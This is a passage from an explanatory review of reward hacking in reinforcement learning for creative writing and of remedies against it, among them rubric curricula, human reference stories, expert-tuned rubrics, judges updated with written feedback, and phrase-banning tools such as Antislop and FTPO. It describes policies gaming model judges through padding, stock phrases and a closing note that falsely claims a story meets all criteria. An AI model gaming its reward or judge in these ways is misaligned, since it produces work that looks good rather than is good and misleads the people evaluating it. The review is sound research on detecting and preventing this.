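The policy also hacked the retrained reward model. Its benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the habits the monitor found were different from those in the first run. The reward model's test accuracy was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so it reflected neither the repair nor the remaining weakness.

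The design of the new pairs may have limited the repair. Every preferred reply had to score in the old reward model's top quarter, so the pairs could pass on that model's other mistaken preferences. The team also retrained the model only once, so the experiment doesn't rule out that repeatedly updating the judge as the policy changes could work better.

In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei and colleagues use adversarial training for the judge, in which another model searches for texts the judge gets wrong and the judge learns from those mistakes. This can fix errors before a policy finds them, but only those the search uncovers. Their work also concerns short texts, which leave little room for padding or an unearned twist.

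### Changing the criteria

A policy has more time to learn how to satisfy a rubric superficially if the rubric never changes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* therefore introduces criteria gradually. For example, training could begin with a criterion for inner conflict, then add one for sensory detail, and later one for an ending that returns to the opening image. A policy that has learned to show inner conflict with a stock sentence about being torn between two choices would then have to meet the new criteria as well. The judge also compares rollouts in pairs instead of scoring each one alone.

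The method needs no new human annotations or stronger teacher model. The policy it trained kept improving past 1,000 training steps, while those trained with the comparison methods levelled off or collapsed within a few hundred. The policy also kept more randomness in its word choice than they did.

On creative writing, the trained model's outputs won 70.5% of comparisons with the base model. The abstract doesn't say who or what judged these comparisons, but the summary for general readers says human readers preferred the trained model's stories 70% of the time. This is encouraging evidence that the training improved the stories, but a comparison with the base model can't show how much of the improvement came from introducing the criteria gradually.

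*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, is named after dropout, the practice of randomly omitting parts of a system during training. For a rubric, this would mean scoring stories on a random subset of the criteria, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one criterion being present. Neither random omission nor a gradual schedule would stop an exploit that works on every criterion. For example, if the judge believes a closing note claiming the story meets all its requirements, the note will earn credit whichever criteria are in use.

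### A human story in every group

Ordinary group training compares the policy's drafts only with one another. If all the drafts share a weakness, even the best one doesn't show how to avoid it. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) added a human story to each group. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 1,388 stories from 100 anthologies, using prompts that a model had reconstructed from the stories.

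For each prompt, the policy writes five drafts, and the judge scores them along with the human story. The human story's advantage is:

A_human = α × (r_human − mean of the drafts' rewards) / (standard deviation of the drafts' rewards)

The weight α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. Suppose the drafts score 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the human story scores 0.70. At full weight, the human story has an advantage of about 1.1, compared with 1.4 for the best draft. If the drafts become more alike, their standard deviation shrinks and the human story's advantage grows, so it still provides a training signal when the drafts alone provide little.

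However, if the judge scores the human story below the average draft, the story's advantage becomes negative, and training pushes the policy away from human writing. To make the judge more discriminating, Rajendhran and colleagues gave it a rubric with up to 151 points of deductions for faults and 100 points for merits. They added a deduction for overwrought language after noticing that models trained towards the merits wrote purple prose. In contrast, the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied mostly rewarded responses for what they included.

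Gemini 3 Flash supplied the training reward, and GPT-5.4 graded the results below. Story Quality is the team's own rubric, and its scores can be negative.

| Version of the 9-billion-parameter model | Story Quality | Story Quality, 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.5 | −11.8 | 59.2 |
| Trained to imitate the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.7 |
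| GRPO without human stories | 49.7 | 37.7 | 69.7 |
| GRPO with human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 | 70.3 |

Most of the improvement came from GRPO with the detailed rubric. The human stories added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 on the longest requests, though each result comes from a single training run. Training the model to imitate the same stories directly made it much worse, so training on human prose was not enough by itself to improve it.

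Two annotators then compared stories without knowing which model had written them. The version trained with human stories won 67.5% of comparisons with the original model, counting ties as half a win (95% interval 55 to 80%). The annotators praised its voice but noticed contradictory details and found some of the language heavy and full of jargon, so the deduction for overwrought language evidently did not eliminate the problem. They did not read stories from the GRPO run without human references, so we can't tell from their preference whether the references helped.

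### Rubrics that favour expert writing

Adding a human-written story would backfire with the judges that Li and colleagues tested in *Aligning Autoresearch*. The researchers removed a section from a published academic paper and had a model write a replacement. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 chose the replacement over the original 63.5 to 84.6% of the time, depending on the writing model and the judge. With an ordinary model-written rubric, the replacement scored higher every time.

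Li's team therefore trains the rubrics before training the writer. One model writes instructions for making rubrics, and another revises the instructions to increase this gap:

gap = average score of expert text − average score of model text

In a small first test, the gap on papers held out from this process rose from −4.2 to 2.76. The early rubrics listed claims and results that a section should include, which rewarded the model for squeezing the whole paper into each section. The later ones rewarded choosing material carefully and writing concisely. Once the policy has trained on these rubrics, the team looks for faults that still distinguish its writing from the experts' and writes new rubrics that target them.

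The team trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on two rounds of rubrics, then tested it on those and on a third round it had never trained on. On a scale where the human original scores 10, the results were:

| Rubrics | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First round, used in training | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| Second round, used in training | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Third round, not used in training | 8.4 | 9.6 |

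The gain on the third round suggests that the policy learned more than how to satisfy particular rubrics. But the larger gain on the first round, and a score above the human original's, suggest that some of the apparent improvement was specific to the rubrics used in training.

The researchers also compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. This result would rarely occur by chance, but the judges had designed the method themselves, and their criteria for an academic introduction may have little to do with fiction.

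The method also applies to stories. A model continues an out-of-copyright book from the middle of a scene, and the author's own continuation serves as the expert text. Li and colleagues report large gains over standard training on this task too.

The gap is harder to interpret for fiction, because the expert texts are old as well as good. A rubric could increase the gap by rewarding old-fashioned diction, which a policy could easily imitate. The instructions tell the optimizer to look for differences in quality and avoid superficial clues, but it may not. Scoring admired contemporary stories with the same rubrics would show whether they reward skill or age.

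### Updating the judge with written feedback

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) updated the judge repeatedly during training. For each update, an expert read a small sample of the policy's current stories and wrote detailed critiques, which the researchers used to improve the judge. The judge, which cost less than the expert, then supplied the rewards until the next update.

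In their story-writing experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 played the part of the expert. The policy and the cheaper judge both started as Qwen3-8B, and the policy wrote stories of about 1,000 words. Training directly on Claude's scores raised the policy's average by 39 points out of 100. Ye and Benton measured how much of that gain the cheaper judges could recover:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / 39

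| Cheaper judge | Share recovered | Stories graded by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with a fixed prompt | 8% | Only to check when to stop |
| Qwen with rubrics revised during training | Up to 35% | About 3,000 in total |
| Qwen fine-tuned on Claude's critiques and scores, small sample | About 80% | 3,000 at first, then 1,500 per update |
| Qwen fine-tuned on Claude's critiques and scores, large sample | 100% | 20,000 at first, then 10,000 per update |

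The written critiques mattered. When the team trained a judge to predict only Claude's scores, using as much data as the large-sample judge had, policies began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. For the small sample, critiques without scores worked as well as critiques with them.

Changing the judge's weights worked better than changing its prompt. Revising the rubric helped little after the first update, and policies soon reached nearly the maximum score on the later rubrics.

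The study also explains when a judge's errors stop training from helping. For a small update, the expected change in the expert's score is approximately:

change ≈ η × average of (expert's score × judge's advantage)

The constant η is the size of the update. Suppose the judge gives four stories advantages of +1, 0, 0 and −1, while the expert scores them 60, 70, 50 and 62. The average product of advantage and expert score is (60 − 62) / 4 = −0.5, so training on this group would slightly lower the expert's score. A developer can estimate the relationship between the judge's advantages and the expert's scores before starting a run, but a clear estimate takes around 1,000 graded samples. A positive relationship did not always lead to better stories, because it weakened as training continued.

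Claude's scores are of limited use as a training target. When Ye and Benton trained directly on them for too long, the policy's stories lost their variety, and they had to choose by hand when to stop training. The experiment shows that a cheaper judge can learn a stronger model's preferences, but not that people will like the resulting stories.

Using a human expert would also take a lot of time. If reading and criticizing a 1,000-word story takes ten minutes, 3,000 stories would take 500 hours, and the starting sample for the large-sample judge would take more than 3,300 hours.

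### Removing phrases directly

Developers can suppress a model's stock phrases without changing the judge. The simplest way is to ban tokens, but many words share tokens. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

The Antislop sampler that Paech and colleagues built waits until the model has written a complete banned phrase. It then goes back to where the phrase began, makes its first token less likely, and chooses again:

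new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The strength s ranges from 0 to 1. At 0.1, the sampler cuts the token's probability to a tenth before rescaling. If a prompt asks for an essay on tapestries, "tapestry" might have a probability of 90% and the next most likely word 2%. The cut leaves "tapestry" at 9%, still the most likely choice. In an ordinary story, "tapestry" might start at 30% and another word at 20%. The cut would lower "tapestry" to 3%, and the sampler would usually choose a different word.

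At full strength, the sampler removed every instance of up to 8,000 banned patterns from Gemma 3 12B's stories, and a model that graded the writing scored it slightly higher than before. Token banning with the same list reduced the writing score to 28 out of 100. But the sampler makes the model rewrite repeatedly, which reduced writing speed by 69 to 96%, so a story took about 3 to 25 times as long.

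To avoid this delay, the team also trained models not to use the phrases, with a method called final token preference optimization (FTPO). Each training example is an unfinished text that stops just before a banned phrase. If the text ends with "Princess", training might make "Elara" less likely and "Nadia", "Freya" and several other names more likely.

FTPO stops raising a replacement's score once it exceeds the banned option's by a set margin. A margin of 2 in the model's raw scores makes the replacement e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the banned option. A further term keeps the scores of unrelated words close to their original values. These limits matter because the banned phrases are often the model's first choices, and large changes to their scores can damage the rest of its writing.

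FTPO reduced Gemma's use of the banned patterns by 83 to 92% while keeping its writing score within 1% of the original. Training with DPO on the same examples reduced their use by 80 to 82% and lowered the score by 6 to 15 points. Models graded the writing in all these tests.

Both Antislop methods can remove a phrase but not an unearned twist, and neither changes what the judge rewards. If a developer resumed training against the same judge, the phrase could return or the policy could learn a substitute, so FTPO is probably most useful after reinforcement learning has finished.

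### Length limits, drift penalties and early stopping

Length controls can create new incentives of their own. The length reward in the run by Wu and colleagues encouraged padding, while Rajendhran and colleagues had the opposite problem. Short stories received inflated scores because they gave the judge fewer sentences in which to find faults. A strong length penalty often destabilized training, so the team also multiplied the reward by:

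length factor = square root of (actual length / requested length), with a minimum of 0.15

A story at a quarter of the requested length keeps half its reward. But if the reward is negative, halving it moves it closer to zero, so a bad story could benefit from being short unless the separate length penalty outweighs this effect. The finished model stayed close to the requested length on shorter stories but wrote only 72% of it when asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words.

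Penalties for drifting from the starting model have worked poorly against model judges, as the runs by Gao's and Liu's teams showed. Baldo and colleagues also included a KL term in their update, but the policy trained on the reward model alone still got worse. They don't specify whether the term limited drift from the starting model or only from a more recent version.

Early stopping was more effective in that run. Without any penalties, keeping the best saved version would have recovered 4.1 of the 5.7 points by which the Dynalize policy led at step 200. The true benefit may be a little smaller, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably partly due to luck.

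Early stopping needs an independent score, so that training can stop when that score peaks. In their runs with revised rubrics, Ye and Benton had Claude grade 100 stories every 50 steps and stopped to update the judge when Claude's scores fell significantly. They found that a policy was hard to repair once it had begun exploiting the judge. Stopping at the peak can't remove a habit that the policy learned before then, or one that the independent score also rewards.

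### Which remedies human readers checked

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from model judges. The table lists the human comparisons for the main training methods and the phrase-removal tools.

| Remedy | Human verdict | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| BRPO with a generative judge | Modestly preferred | The supervised model it started from |
| BRPO with a generative judge | No clear difference | The same starting model trained against a reward model |
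| Penalties added during training | None | – |
| Criteria introduced gradually | Preferred 70% of the time | The base model |
| A human story in every group | 67.5%, with ties as half a win | The original model |
| Rubrics that favour expert writing | 16 wins, 2 losses, on academic papers | The untrained model |
| Judge updated with written feedback | None | – |
| Antislop sampler and FTPO | None | – |

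Readers chose between two differently trained policies only in the second BRPO comparison, and those policies differed in both judge and algorithm. The other human evaluations show that training improved on the starting model, which can also happen with an ordinary judge before overoptimization begins. To isolate a remedy's effect, a team would have to train two policies against the same judge, with and without the remedy, and ask readers to compare stories from late in both runs.
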